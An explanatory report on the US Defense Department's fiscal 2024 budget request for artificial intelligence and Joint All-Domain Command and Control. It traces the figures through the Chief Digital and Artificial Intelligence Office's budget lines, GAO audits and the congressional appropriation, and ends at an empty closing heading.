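# The Pentagon's Fiscal 2024 Budget Request for Artificial Intelligence, the CDAO and JADC2

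## What did the Pentagon request in March 2023?

On 13 March 2023, the US Department of Defense published the details of its $842.0 billion budget request for fiscal year 2024 (FY2024), which ran from 1 October 2023 to 30 September 2024. The request included $1.8 billion for artificial intelligence and $1.4 billion for Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), an effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed services. President Joe Biden had sent the request to Congress on 9 March.

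Both figures appear on a single slide of the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request* (2023), a briefing from the office of the Comptroller, the department's chief financial officer. The AI money was to help the department adopt "responsible AI/ML-enabled capabilities on secure and reliable platforms" (ML is machine learning, the technique behind most current AI), develop a workforce, and manage and modernize data across the department. Data management could include work that uses no machine learning, such as cataloguing supply records, so the $1.8 billion is not necessarily for AI software alone. The slide gives even less detail on JADC2, for which the money would deliver "information advantage at the speed of relevance across all domains and partners". C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military networks, noted at the time that this did not make clear how the Pentagon would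 use the funds.

AI made up only about 0.2 percent of the $842.0 billion request, and JADC2 a little less. The same briefing lists $13.5 billion for cyberspace activities and $33.3 billion for space. These totals are grouped by theme and can overlap, so they can't be added up to reach $842.0 billion. The B-21 bomber, for example, counts towards both the $61.1 billion for air power and the $37.7 billion for nuclear modernization.

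The total request was $26.0 billion, or 3.2 percent, above the level Congress had enacted for FY2023, excluding supplemental funding for Ukraine and other purposes. *FY2024 Defense Budget Request*, a Congressional Research Service report, put the increase at 0.8 percent after inflation (Keys and McGarry, 2023).

### From request to money

A budget request provides no money by itself. It is the President's proposal, and Congress then acts on it in two separate steps.

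Each year, Congress first passes a defense policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which approves programmes and recommends an amount for each but does not provide the money. The money comes from appropriations acts, which different committees write. Most of the department's funds come from one of these, the Department of Defense Appropriations Act. If the NDAA and the appropriation give different amounts for the same programme, the appropriated amount applies. Once the President signs the appropriation, the department can commit the money by awarding contracts and hiring people. It spends the money as payments come due, which for a research project may be a year or more later.

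If Congress has not passed appropriations by 1 October, when the fiscal year starts, it normally passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds agencies, generally at the previous year's rate and without new programmes. Congress did not complete the FY2024 defense appropriation until March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year.

Congress divides the Pentagon's funding into accounts by type of spending, and the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Materials* for FY2024 include a separate book for each main type: military personnel, operation and maintenance, procurement, research, and construction. The research account (in full, research, development, test and evaluation) matters most for new technology. The department requested $145.0 billion for it, 4.0 percent more than the year before. Part of that account goes to the Army, Navy and Air Force departments, and part is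 "defense-wide", meaning it funds Pentagon offices and agencies outside those three.

Within the research account the department groups work into budget activities, such as basic research or management support, and within each activity there are numbered budget lines. A small line makes a convenient example. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, an entry in a commercial database of government spending, has these particulars:

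| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Account | Research, development, test and evaluation, defense-wide |
| Budget activity | 6, management support |
| Budget line | 0606135D8Z, CDAO Activities |
| FY2024 request | $17.2 million |

Congress could raise or cut the office's $17.2 million for this purpose. It had no comparable way to change the $1.8 billion for AI, because the department had reached that total by adding up money from many budget lines, and the total is hard to trace back to them.

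### The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office

The line in the example belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central office for data, analytics and AI. The abbreviation also stands for the official who runs it. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created the post in a memorandum of 8 December 2021. She wrote that many parts of the department had made progress with data and AI but needed "stronger alignment and synchronization". The office began work on 1 February 2022.

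Hicks built it out of four existing organisations, and the terms differed from one to the next, as the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022) shows:

- The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department had founded in June 2018, gave way to the CDAO altogether. The new office became its successor and inherited its authority to make purchases.
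- The Defense Digital Service, a team of technologists, stayed in being. The CDAO became its supervisor, one level below the Secretary and Deputy Secretary.
- Advana, the data analytics office under the Comptroller, moved across with its staff and resources, as far as existing law allowed.
- The Chief Data Officer's staff moved too, but the officer could not follow completely. The NDAA for FY2020 required the Chief Data Officer to report through the department's Chief Information Officer, and a memorandum cannot override a statute. Hicks told the CDAO to draft a proposal for changing the law.

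The last of these problems had been resolved by November 2024, when Hicks approved a formal charter for the office. Under that charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), the CDAO also served as the department's Chief Data Officer.

The office wrote the department's strategy for data and AI and tried to remove rules that slowed their adoption. It ran shared infrastructure on which other organisations could build their own tools. When a tool worked in one place, the office could extend it to the whole department, and in a crisis it could send in digital specialists at short notice. The 2024 charter also gave it the job of developing methods for testing AI systems, and of applying the ethical principles for AI that the Secretary of Defense had adopted in February 2020. The department calls such practices "responsible" AI.

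The CDAO did not buy or build all of the military's AI, though. Much of its job was to help the services and defense agencies with projects that they ran and paid for themselves. The department's catalogue listed at least 685 AI projects under way in 2021, several of them tied to major weapons, C4ISRNET reported, citing the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress. The CDAO's budget is therefore not the same as the department's AI total, and either can change without the other changing.

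### Joint All-Domain Command and Control

JADC2 is harder to identify than the CDAO because it is neither an office nor a product. Hicks later described it to a symposium as a mixture of concepts, technologies, policies, tools and talent, and said it "isn't a platform, or a single system", ExecutiveGov reported in 2024. By then it had been renamed Combined JADC2 (CJADC2), with "Combined" referring to allies and partners. Defense officials have said that the work will probably never be formally finished.

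Suppose an Air Force F-35 on patrol detects a cruise missile flying low over the sea towards an island base. An Army air defense battery on the island has interceptors that could stop the missile, but the missile is still below the horizon of the battery's radar. Without a direct connection, the pilot reports to an Air Force control center, which passes the report to an Army one, and the missile may cover most of the remaining distance before the battery has a usable position for it. JADC2 is meant to send the aircraft's data over a shared network to the Army's fire-control system. Software there would pick the battery as the best placed to respond, a commander would approve, and the battery could fire before its own radar detects the missile.

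For this to work, the Army system has to read the Air Force data, and the data has to be accurate enough to aim with. The network must also keep working while an enemy tries to jam it. AI could help sort incoming reports and match targets to weapons, which is one reason the two budget items often appear together. But much of JADC2 is ordinary communications equipment, data standards and cybersecurity.

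JADC2 is meant to join the services together, but they pursued it through separate projects. The Army had Project Convergence, while the Navy and the Marine Corps shared Project Overmatch. The Air Force and the Space Force were working on the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS), according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon requesting more than $3B for AI, JADC2*. Congress had already tried to audit JADC2 spending by the time of the request. According to C4ISRNET, the total cost was hard to determine because the services made separate contributions and some details were too sensitive to publish.

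### The official case for the request

Officials' first justification for the budget was China. The National Defense Strategy of October 2022 had named China as the department's "pacing challenge", the competitor against which it should measure its modernization, and Russia as an "acute" threat. In the statement released with the budget (Department of Defense, 2023), Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin called the request the most strategy-driven the department had ever produced and said it would "sharpen our edge" as China raced to modernize its military.

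Hicks described the aim as deterrence. She told reporters on 13 March that the best measure of success was for China's leaders to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day". *Lethal, Resilient, Agile Joint Force Basis for Defense Budget Request*, the Department of Defense's news report of the event, adds that she wanted them to reach the same conclusion in 2027, 2035 and 2049.

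Hicks said the department was also investing in capabilities, including JADC2, that link the parts of a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. She said these capabilities were less visible than munitions, platforms and forces but "no less important", and promised that JADC2 would bring proven improvements to troops within four years. Michael McCord, the Comptroller, conceded that JADC2 was not "the biggest number in the budget" but called it a "very central organizing concept" for how the department was trying to link information together.

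The Pentagon gave less public reasoning for AI. Hicks named it as one of several key technologies to advance with industry, and Edwards (2023), reporting on the same briefing, also mentions directed energy and quantum sensors. The Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Overview* (2023), the main explanatory book for the request, lists "Trusted AI and Autonomy" among 14 critical technology areas. It places the area in a group where commercial activity is already vigorous, so the military's problem is mostly adoption. The book also lists AI among the technologies that could change the character of conflict and disrupt military supply chains.

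These are reasons to spend money on AI, but neither the Comptroller's slide nor the technology pages of the overview explain why the request should be $1.8 billion rather than half or twice as much. The technology pages give no total for AI, although they give one of $2.6 billion for microelectronics and name several of the efforts it would fund.

Officials talked more about procurement than about AI or JADC2. Hicks described the request as "first and foremost" a procurement budget, which Air & Space Forces Magazine read as a shift from the Biden administration's first two requests, which had emphasized research. The department wanted a record $170 billion for procurement, and officials focused on fighters, ships and missiles that it could field fairly soon. McCord stressed continuity, presenting the budget as a deeper commitment to the strategy that had guided the previous year's request.

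Some Republicans in Congress doubted that $842 billion was enough, given the growth of Chinese military spending. Hicks answered that relative spending would not determine who wins a war, and she pointed to Russia's poor performance in Ukraine despite its manpower and arms, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Kathleen Hicks Defends White House’s $842B Pentagon Budget*. Inside Defense reported that she also said there was no such thing as a "no-risk" budget.

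She was more worried about delays. By her count, the department had spent a total of four years since FY2011 under continuing resolutions, which held up new programmes, training and staff moves. She considered that time lost in the competition with China, and warned Congress that "more money cannot buy back this lost time".

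## What were the AI and JADC2 figures made of?

The department does not appear to have published a list of the budget lines that make up its $1.8 billion for AI. A separate budget document from May 2023 shows $941 million, and much of the rest was probably for AI inside larger systems. In July 2023, a senior budget official named the parts of the $1.4 billion for JADC2. Her list included $615 million for the CDAO, the department's AI office, so both figures may include some of the same money.

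### The CDAO's research lines

The CDAO had three lines in the defense-wide part of the research account, for which the department requested $666.8 million in all.

| Budget line | FY2024 request | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration and validation | $615.2 million | Building and testing data, analytics and AI tools for the whole department |
| Military intelligence | $34.4 million | Joint AI work with the intelligence agencies |
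| CDAO Activities | $17.2 million | Management support |

The department explains each line to Congress in a justification book. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, which summarises the book's pages on the largest line, lists decision-support tools for planning military campaigns, powerful computers for testing AI, and software that continuously assesses how well AI systems perform. The line would also fund research hubs and standards that would let different AI systems work together. Some of the planned work was closer to ordinary data analysis, such as extending the office's analytics platform, Advana, so that a safety council could study the services' records of aviation accidents.

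The intelligence line was for developing algorithms, preparing data, and experimenting with sharing AI between the department and the intelligence agencies. HigherGov notes that further details are classified.

These three lines were probably not the office's whole budget. Day-to-day costs, such as civilian pay and support contracts, normally come from the separate operation and maintenance account. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's operating budget as an example of such spending in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), its review of the department's AI strategies. The CDAO succeeded that center, so it probably had similar costs on top of the $666.8 million.

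### AI in other budget lines

The services and other defense agencies had their own AI money, and not all of it was clearly labelled. The Army requested $24.1 million in one AI line and $13.2 million in another. The Navy had a $181.0 million line in which AI was one of several projects. According to HigherGov's *Digital Warfare Office*, the other projects included decision-support tools and radio datalinks for weapons. A Department of Defense justification for a defense-wide testing programme includes a $47.4 million project for testing autonomy and AI, alongside projects for directed energy, cyberspace and space.

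The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage research, also develops AI for the military. Neither the Comptroller's slide nor the May 2023 document gives DARPA's share of the AI total.

Spending on embedded AI, which the department pays for as part of a larger system, is the hardest to count. A drone programme might cost $100 million, of which $8 million goes on software that recognises vehicles in video. Someone adding up AI spending could count the $8 million if the budget documents list it separately. They often don't, so the only options may be to count the whole $100 million or nothing. This probably helps explain why keyword searches of budget documents have produced AI totals above $20 billion.

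### The $941 million in the information technology budget

In May 2023 the department published more detail on its $58.5 billion request for information technology and cyberspace activities, which formed part of the $842.0 billion. In the Department of Defense's *President’s Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023), a table divides the unclassified technology request by purpose. The row for AI comes to $941 million:

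| Part of the department | AI request |
|---|---|
| Army | $241 million |
| Navy, including the Marine Corps | $63 million |
| Air Force, including the Space Force | $69 million |
| Defense-wide | $568 million |

According to a note under the table, the CDAO provides the department's total for AI, which includes embedded AI that the technology budget does not capture. The gap results from the department's financial rules, which exempt organisations from reporting technology embedded in weapon systems because, as GAO explained, it is "not readily identifiable in the budget".

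If all of the $941 million counts towards the $1.8 billion, about $0.9 billion is left. That could be embedded AI, classified work, or research not reported as information technology. The department has not said how much belongs to each.

The individual budget lines do not match the table's AI entries. The CDAO's three research lines total $666.8 million, but the whole defense-wide AI entry is only $568 million. At least $99 million of the CDAO's research request must therefore have been outside the AI row, perhaps under command and control, which has its own row. The Army's two AI lines total $37.3 million and can account for only a small part of its $241 million AI entry, so most of the Army's AI money must have been in lines with other names. The Navy's $181.0 million line is almost three times the service's entire AI entry, so most of that line cannot have counted as AI.

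A pie chart in the same document gives a much smaller number for AI, $365, under a label that reads "Dollars in Millions". The label is wrong, because the chart's four slices add up to 58,484,012 and the total request was $58,484 million. The slices must be in thousands of dollars, which makes the AI slice $365,000, far too little to be the department's AI spending. The chart also gives a much lower figure for cloud computing than the text does, $333 million rather than $2.3 billion. The chart may count most AI and cloud projects in the large slice for business systems and infrastructure, or its data may be faulty, but in either case the table is the better guide.

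Some press reports placed the entire $1.8 billion in the research account. They may be right, but nobody outside the department can confirm this without a breakdown by account. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lends them some support by describing the previous year's AI figure as part of science and technology spending, which is research money. But the technology budget draws on seven types of appropriation, and $33 billion of its $58.5 billion is for operation and maintenance. The table does not divide the AI row by account, so some of the $941 million could come from outside research.

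### How the department counted its AI projects

The department had been trying to count its AI work since 2021, on Congress's orders. In December 2020, in the statement accompanying that year's appropriations, Congress gave the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center 120 days to produce an inventory of all AI activities, with the budget line and planned funding for each. Congress was concerned that the department and the services were not coordinating their many AI programmes.

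The center delivered a first version in April 2021, using the machine-readable budget documents, which covered research and procurement. This version listed 685 projects and budget accounts, including 135 from the information technology budget. The center classified them as "core AI", "AI enabled" or "AI enabling". GAO left the definitions of these categories out of its public report because the department considered the definitions sensitive.

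GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a separate report from February 2022 on AI for weapon systems, breaks the inventory down:

| Part of the department | Research projects | Procurement projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 209 | 23 | 232 |
| Navy | 176 | 39 | 215 |
| Air Force and Space Force | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Marine Corps | 26 | 7 | 33 |
| Other | 117 | 8 | 125 |

The number of projects is a poor guide to how the money was divided. Organisations outside the services had 18 percent of the projects in 2021, but the defense-wide share of the AI row in the FY2024 technology budget was 60 percent. The two sources cover different years and different kinds of spending, so the comparison is rough.

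The inventory's count of 685 projects was too low. It left out all classified work and everything funded by operation and maintenance money, because the documents for those programmes were not yet machine-readable. Officials could not estimate how many projects they had missed.

They could not give a total cost either. The budget documents had no separate line for AI and did not show how much of a project's cost went to AI. GAO concluded in February 2022 that the department was "unable to identify the overall funding directed toward AI". Yet two months later, the department published a $1.1 billion figure for AI in its FY2023 request, and in March 2023 it published the $1.8 billion figure. It may have improved its methods or counted only the spending it could easily identify. The public documents do not describe how the CDAO compiled the total.

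Part of the difficulty was that the department's organisations did not define AI or track AI work consistently, as GAO found when it surveyed 39 of them. GAO also reviewed nine of the department's AI strategies and plans, and none fully described the money and other resources they would need.

GAO made seven recommendations in its March 2022 report, and the department agreed with all of them. By the second half of 2025, GAO had closed six as implemented. Two of the six bear directly on the budget figures:

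- **Common terms.** The CDAO issued a shared vocabulary for data and AI on 1 September 2023, almost six months after the department had published the $1.8 billion.
- **A plan for the inventory.** The center had intended to build a database tool on Advana that would add the missing projects and their funding, but it had no complete schedule for the work. After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the White House budget office asked the department for a plan to capture its AI investments. The department's reply included the schedule that GAO wanted.

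GAO closed the second of these because the department now had a plan, not because it had a complete inventory. If the department was still planning how to capture its AI investments in late 2023, the $1.8 billion figure from March of that year is best treated as an estimate.

The remaining recommendation was to define who is responsible for what when several organisations work together on AI. By August 2025 the CDAO had still not published the directive that was supposed to set out these roles.

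### Missing guidance on buying AI

In June 2023, while Congress was considering the request, GAO reported that many parts of the department were already acquiring AI without department-wide guidance on how to do it. The department planned to write some but had no timeline. The services had no guidance of their own, and military officials told GAO that guidance would be helpful.

Buying AI differs from buying ordinary software because an AI system learns from data and needs monitoring after it enters service. Auditors asked 13 private companies what they consider when they acquire AI, and some stressed the rights to data and intellectual property. For instance, if a contract leaves the training data with the supplier, the military may struggle to have another company retrain the system. Tradewind, a marketplace the CDAO runs to speed up AI purchases, already had informal advice on negotiating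 such rights, but it was not binding on the rest of the department.

GAO recommended guidance for the department as a whole and for the Army, Navy and Air Force, and the department accepted all four recommendations. The CDAO published an AI adoption strategy in November 2023, and by May 2025 its draft framework to help with acquisition decisions was still under internal review. GAO rated the department-wide recommendation as partially addressed. The other three were still open because the services were waiting for the CDAO before finishing their own guidance. The Air Force expected to have its version by January 2026.

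### The five parts of the JADC2 figure

JADC2 had no budget line of its own, as Breaking Defense (2023), a trade publication, noted when the request came out. Kathleen Miller, the deputy under secretary in the Comptroller's office, broke down the $1.4 billion at an industry symposium in July 2023. Carberry, in *Congress Seeks Clarity on JADC2 Spending*, reported the amounts she gave:

| Recipient | Work | FY2024 request |
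|---|---|---|
| CDAO | Shared data layer, command applications and experiments | $615 million |
| Air Force | Advanced Battle Management System | $500 million |
| Navy | Project Overmatch | $192 million |
| Army | Project Convergence | $66 million |
| Joint Staff | Oversight of the department's JADC2 team | $28 million |

These add up to $1,401 million. The CDAO's share is the largest, at 44 percent, because the office was responsible for the data layer meant to let the services' systems exchange information. It also ran the Global Information Dominance Experiments, a series of tests of JADC2 tools.

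In its budget justification, the Department of the Air Force requested $500.6 million for the Advanced Battle Management System, its JADC2 project, to pay for architecture, digital infrastructure and software. Federal Budget IQ, which analyses government spending, considered the Air Force's JADC2 funding the most transparent of the three services' because only the Air Force had a dedicated budget line for its project.

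Miller said the $1.4 billion covered only part of the cost of connecting the force. It left out much of the hardware, such as sensors, radars and communications systems. In the earlier cruise missile example, it would mostly pay for the software and shared data standards linking the F-35 that detects the missile to the Army battery that shoots it down, but not for the F-35 or the battery.

She also said that the money belonged in research budgets because the services were still analysing, testing and adjusting concepts. Federal Budget IQ, however, found JADC2 spending in at least six research lines, one procurement line and several operation and maintenance lines that paid for exercises. Both accounts can be true if the procurement and exercise money was outside the $1.4 billion, but neither she nor Federal Budget IQ said so explicitly. The department's plan for JADC2, which Hicks signed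 in March 2022 and which includes the resources required, is classified.

### Did the department count some money twice?

Miller's $615 million for the CDAO matches the office's demonstration and validation line, for which the department requested $615.2 million. She seems to have counted the entire line as JADC2. But it was the main research line of the department's AI office, and the justification book describes most of its work in terms of data and AI, so the same money could also be in the $1.8 billion.

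Any overlap would lower the combined total. Without overlap, the two figures add up to $3.2 billion, and DefenseScoop reported "more than $3B" in a March 2023 headline. If both figures include the whole CDAO line, the department was requesting only about $2.6 billion for AI and JADC2 together.

Some overlap is likely. The CDAO compiled the AI total and is unlikely to have left out its own largest line. The $568 million of defense-wide AI in the technology budget would also be hard to reach without that line, because the office's other two research lines total less than $52 million.

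In at least one case, however, Miller's office was evidently trying to separate general AI spending from JADC2. Miller mentioned a further $385 million for AI, machine learning and similar work that would benefit JADC2, but she left it out of the $1.4 billion because its purpose was broader. It is not clear from Carberry's report which budget lines the $385 million came from.

Some of the $615 million was also probably not for JADC2. Studying aviation accidents, for example, has little to do with linking sensors to weapons. When Senate appropriators later proposed a single line for defense-wide JADC2 work, they moved only $235 million into it from the CDAO, according to Federal Budget IQ. If the rest of the CDAO's money was for general data and AI work, Miller's total for JADC2 was about $380 million too high.

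No published document explains how the AI and JADC2 totals relate. Miller's breakdown covers only JADC2, the note in the technology budget covers only AI, and the department does not appear to have publicly reconciled the two.

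## What did Congress do with the request?

Congress provided $749.6 million for the CDAO's main work on data, AI and JADC2, $98.0 million more than the department had requested for the same work. It also divided the money among new budget lines, so the office's largest line appears to have lost 43 percent of its funding. President Biden signed the appropriation on 23 March 2024. Congress did not vote on the $1.8 billion total for AI or the $1.4 billion total for JADC2.

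### What the appropriations committees wanted

The House Appropriations Committee acted first, in June 2023. Its *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) recommended $826.4 billion in discretionary funding, only $286 million more than the request. But the committee cut about $20 billion from programmes it considered delayed, too expensive or poorly justified, and used the money elsewhere in the bill.

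On AI, their main complaint was that the department often ignored or underused automation and AI in its business operations, while private companies had readily adopted both. They proposed cutting $1.1 billion from the budget for civilian staff, arguing in part that such technologies could replace manual work. The final act made a similar cut, removing $1.2 billion that the department had wanted for hiring more civilians, according to the House Appropriations Committee's summary of the act, *Defense Appropriations Act, 2024*.

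The Senate appropriators were more interested in the CDAO itself. Their bill of 27 July totaled $831.8 billion, including $8.0 billion in emergency funding, and added $281 million to the request for AI, according to Shephard Media's *US to increase funds for artificial intelligence capabilities in FY2024*. Half of the increase, $141 million, would go to DARPA, the research agency, rather than to the CDAO. It was for carrying out recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018 and which issued its final report in 2021. MeriTalk reported that another $90 million would speed up the department's adoption of AI and bring the CDAO's plans forward by a year.

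Those two amounts leave $50 million unexplained. The Senate Appropriations Committee's report, *Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023), includes an increase of exactly that amount for an "autonomy enterprise platform", which was probably the third part.

The senators also proposed moving $172.7 million of the CDAO's money into a new budget line for Alpha-1, a programme to give the rest of the department shared tools for building and using AI. They reasoned that AI development is decentralised by nature, because each service and command has to fit the technology to its own work. But they thought a central office could still save them effort by offering good common tools, so that a command with useful data would not have to build everything from scratch.

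The senators were more critical of JADC2. They wrote that the department had made progress in defining what it needed but had not paid enough attention to how to buy and fund it. Several efforts had similar aims. Besides the three service projects, the request included a Joint Fires Network, a high priority for the commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific. The department had sometimes described this network as the near-term solution and its JADC2 team's work as the long-term one. The senators wanted the two to reinforce each other.

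They also found the defense-wide money for JADC2 too "diffuse" for overseers to tell which activities it paid for and who was responsible. They proposed a single budget line for all defense-wide JADC2 work and the Joint Fires Network, including the $235.3 million from the CDAO. The services' own projects would stay in their own lines.

### The authorization act

Biden signed the NDAA on 22 December 2023. It authorized the $874.2 billion requested for national defense, which includes nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy. It authorized $145.9 billion for the Pentagon's research account, $965 million more than requested, according to McGarry (2024), *FY2024 NDAA Funding Authorizations and Legislative Activity*.

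These amounts did not bind the appropriators. In March 2024 Congress appropriated $148.3 billion for research, about $2.4 billion more than it had authorized three months earlier. The law requires Congress to authorize defense appropriations each year, but GAO has concluded, as McGarry notes, that ignoring the requirement has "no practical consequences", and an appropriation without authorization is just as valid.

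The act's policy provisions mattered more for JADC2. Congress ordered the Pentagon to clearly define responsibilities for managing it and to brief lawmakers every quarter, Defense One (2023) reported. Congress also required a unified strategy for the datalinks that aircraft, ships and ground units use to exchange data.

The House and Senate bills contained different AI provisions, according to the texts published by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The Senate bill would have required the department to update its AI plans and strategies and hold a competition for technology that detects and watermarks the output of generative AI. The House bill included a process for ensuring that the department developed and used AI responsibly. Both bills went to negotiators, so a section in either one did not necessarily become law.

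### Almost six months of stopgap funding

The fiscal year began on 1 October 2023 without a defense appropriation, and Congress kept the Defense Department running with a series of continuing resolutions. According to Mondaq, the last one funded some agencies until 8 March 2024 and others, including the Pentagon, until 22 March.

Under these resolutions, the CDAO could not yet count on any increase Congress might approve, and Alpha-1 did not yet have its own budget line.

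Craig Martell, who headed the CDAO, told reporters on 22 February 2024 that his office had to "cannibalize some things" to keep others going, Demarest reported. He said the budget uncertainty hurt recruitment, training and what he called AI scaffolding, the shared infrastructure that makes models accurate and useful to the military. His developers were supposed to sit beside the people who used their software and keep changing it in response, which he considered "very difficult, if not impossible" under a continuing resolution.

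Martell was making a case for his own budget, and in the remarks Demarest quotes, he does not name the projects he cut or give the amounts involved. His remarks do fit Hicks's warning to Congress eleven months earlier about time lost to continuing resolutions. But Martell said he did not take the continuing resolution "to be a slight against us."

### The CDAO's largest line

The amounts in the final act come from the joint explanatory statement, which gives the figure for each budget line and the reason for each change. Kay Granger, chair of the House Appropriations Committee, submitted it on 22 March, and the Congressional Record published it as *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Ms. Granger* (2024).

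The department had requested $615.2 million for the CDAO's demonstration and validation line, and Congress provided $351.7 million. Most of the difference went to other lines:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Request | $615.2 million |
| Moved to a new JADC2 line | −$262.95 million |
| Moved to a new Alpha-1 line | −$44.9 million |
| Cut: "big play" pilot | −$19.5 million |
| Cut: experiments | −$13.4 million |
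| All other changes, net | about +$77 million |
| Enacted | $351.7 million |

Appropriators call the first two changes functional transfers, meaning that Congress lists the money elsewhere but keeps its purpose the same. Together, the two transfers removed $307.85 million, more than the line's total decrease.

The two cuts totaled $32.9 million, about 5 percent of the request for the line. Congress rejected the "big play" pilot because the department had not defined it, and reduced funding for experiments it considered overpriced.

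To find out whether the CDAO's work gained or lost overall, it is necessary to follow the money into the new lines. Alpha-1 received $54.9 million and JADC2 received $343.0 million. Some of the money for these lines came from outside the CDAO's largest line, so the right comparison is with everything the department had requested for the same work, which was $651.6 million:

| Work | Requested | Enacted | Change |
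|---|---|---|---|
| JADC2 line | $287.0 million | $343.0 million | +$56.0 million |
| CDAO's largest line and Alpha-1 | $364.6 million | $406.6 million | +$42.0 million |
| Total | $651.6 million | $749.6 million | +$98.0 million |

The total rose by 15 percent. The CDAO's largest line and Alpha-1 gained $42.0 million despite the $32.9 million in cuts, so Congress must have added at least $74.9 million to them. Comparing the $749.6 million with the original $615.2 million overstates the increase, at $134.4 million, because $36.4 million of the request had been in other lines.

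The House Appropriations Committee also gives $749.6 million, but describes it as money for the "digital transformation of business practices" through the CDAO. That description is poor because almost half of the money was for JADC2. The figure also excludes the office's two smaller research lines, for intelligence work and management.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Bill Summary* (2024) puts the increase for AI at more than $100 million above the request. This is close to the $98.0 million, but it probably measures something different, because more than half of the $98.0 million was for JADC2 and the committee may have counted AI money in other organisations' budget lines. Both figures are well below the $281 million the committee had proposed in July.

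They had also wanted to move $172.7 million of the CDAO's money into Alpha-1, but the final act moved only $44.9 million. The rest could still pay for similar work, though not from a separate budget line.

### Why the JADC2 line is neither a windfall nor a cut

Of the $343.0 million for JADC2, only $56.0 million was new. The department had already requested the other $287.0 million in other lines, including the $262.95 million from the CDAO. A budget table shows a rise from zero to $343.0 million because the JADC2 line did not exist when the department made its request.

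Comparing the same line with the $1.4 billion that the department requested for JADC2 also wrongly suggests a cut of about three quarters. The new line covers defense-wide work, whereas the $1.4 billion also included about $758 million for Air Force, Navy and Army projects. Congress decided on those in the services' own budget lines.

The transfer also bears on double counting, because Congress moved only 43 percent of the CDAO line that Miller had apparently counted in full. This suggests that more than $350 million of the line was for work other than JADC2.

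A new line changes how freely the department can use the money, even when the amount stays the same. The department can generally shift funds between projects within a line, but it needs Congress's advance approval to move larger amounts from one research line to another. For FY2024, the limit on total transfers for the year without that approval was $15 million or 20 percent of the line, whichever was less. That came to $15 million for JADC2 and about $11 million for the smaller Alpha-1 line. With all the money in a single CDAO line, the office could have moved much more from JADC2 to, say, a data platform.

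### The reports Congress asked for

The final act also preserved many of the instructions the committees had written the previous summer. Directions in the House and Senate reports carried the same weight as those in the joint explanatory statement, unless the statement specifically said otherwise. The Senate report contained two sets of instructions on AI and JADC2.

**Alpha-1.** The head of the CDAO had to report within 60 days of the act, by 22 May 2024, on what each participating service, command and agency was supposed to achieve in FY2024 and how much money it had for the work. This would give Congress some of the information missing from the AI total, at least for one programme. The senators separately encouraged the department to improve how it presented AI spending in its next budget request.

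The Secretary of Defense had 90 days, until 21 June, to name a single official responsible for developing and acquiring JADC2. He also had to provide a multi-year funding plan for the parts the whole department would share, and a method for choosing between quick fixes and longer-term work. Progress briefings would follow twice a year, in addition to the quarterly briefings the NDAA required.

### AI money outside the CDAO

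As well as adding money for the CDAO, Congress gave an extra $841.8 million to the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon organisation that brings commercial technology into the military. Of this, $589.4 million was for fielding (getting finished products to troops) and $131.9 million was for prototypes.

DIU works with suppliers of many technologies besides AI, so the whole increase cannot be counted as AI spending. Congress gave DIU's director 120 days to list the new projects for FY2024, with their costs, risks and plans for handing them over to the military services.

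The act also included more than $200 million for Replicator, the department's effort to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were to be "attritable", or cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Much of their cost is for airframes, hulls, engines and radios, so, as with other embedded AI, it is hard to tell how much of the money is for AI. Congress required a briefing within 60 days on the spending planned for each system through FY2029, and a separate report on companies that had already demonstrated similar systems.

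### Two common mistakes

The final appropriation was about $825 billion, roughly what the Pentagon had requested for the same accounts. The full request of $842.0 billion also included $16.7 billion for military construction and family housing, which Congress funds in another act. People sometimes mistake the resulting $17 billion difference for a cut.

The request for activities covered by the defense appropriations act was $826.2 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2024 Defense Appropriations* (2023). On the same basis, Congress provided $824.5 billion, which was $1.7 billion, or 0.2 percent, less than the request. The rounder figure of $825 billion also includes about half a billion dollars of mandatory spending, which other laws control.

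The second mistake concerns AI. RealClearInvestigations' *Pentagon Has No Clear Plan For $1.8 Billion AI Budget* (6 March 2024) claimed that the department did not know how it would use AI "despite receiving $1.8 billion for that purpose in this year's budget". The $1.8 billion was the amount requested, and the department had not received it. It was still operating under a continuing resolution, and Biden did not sign the appropriation until 23 March.

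The article attributed to GAO the claim that the department lacked a plan. GAO's December 2023 report had found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce, or which positions required people with AI skills. The article misreported this as the department being unable to identify how it planned to use AI, and which jobs AI might replace. The same GAO report lists many potential uses, including analysing surveillance, recommending troop movements and predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

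The department did have a problem with its AI workforce, though. It had described the tasks and skills that belong to different AI jobs, but nobody was responsible for the remaining steps, such as marking those jobs in its personnel databases. Without these steps, it could not properly assess its current AI workforce or forecast how many people it would need. Its plans also used different terms for the same staff, such as "digital talent" and "innovation workforce".

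GAO made three recommendations, and the department partially agreed with them. In August 2024 the department said it would finish marking the jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to carry out the recommendation in full. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. Two recommendations were still open, and the department had partially addressed the third, on making the plans consistent.

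## How does the request compare with other years?

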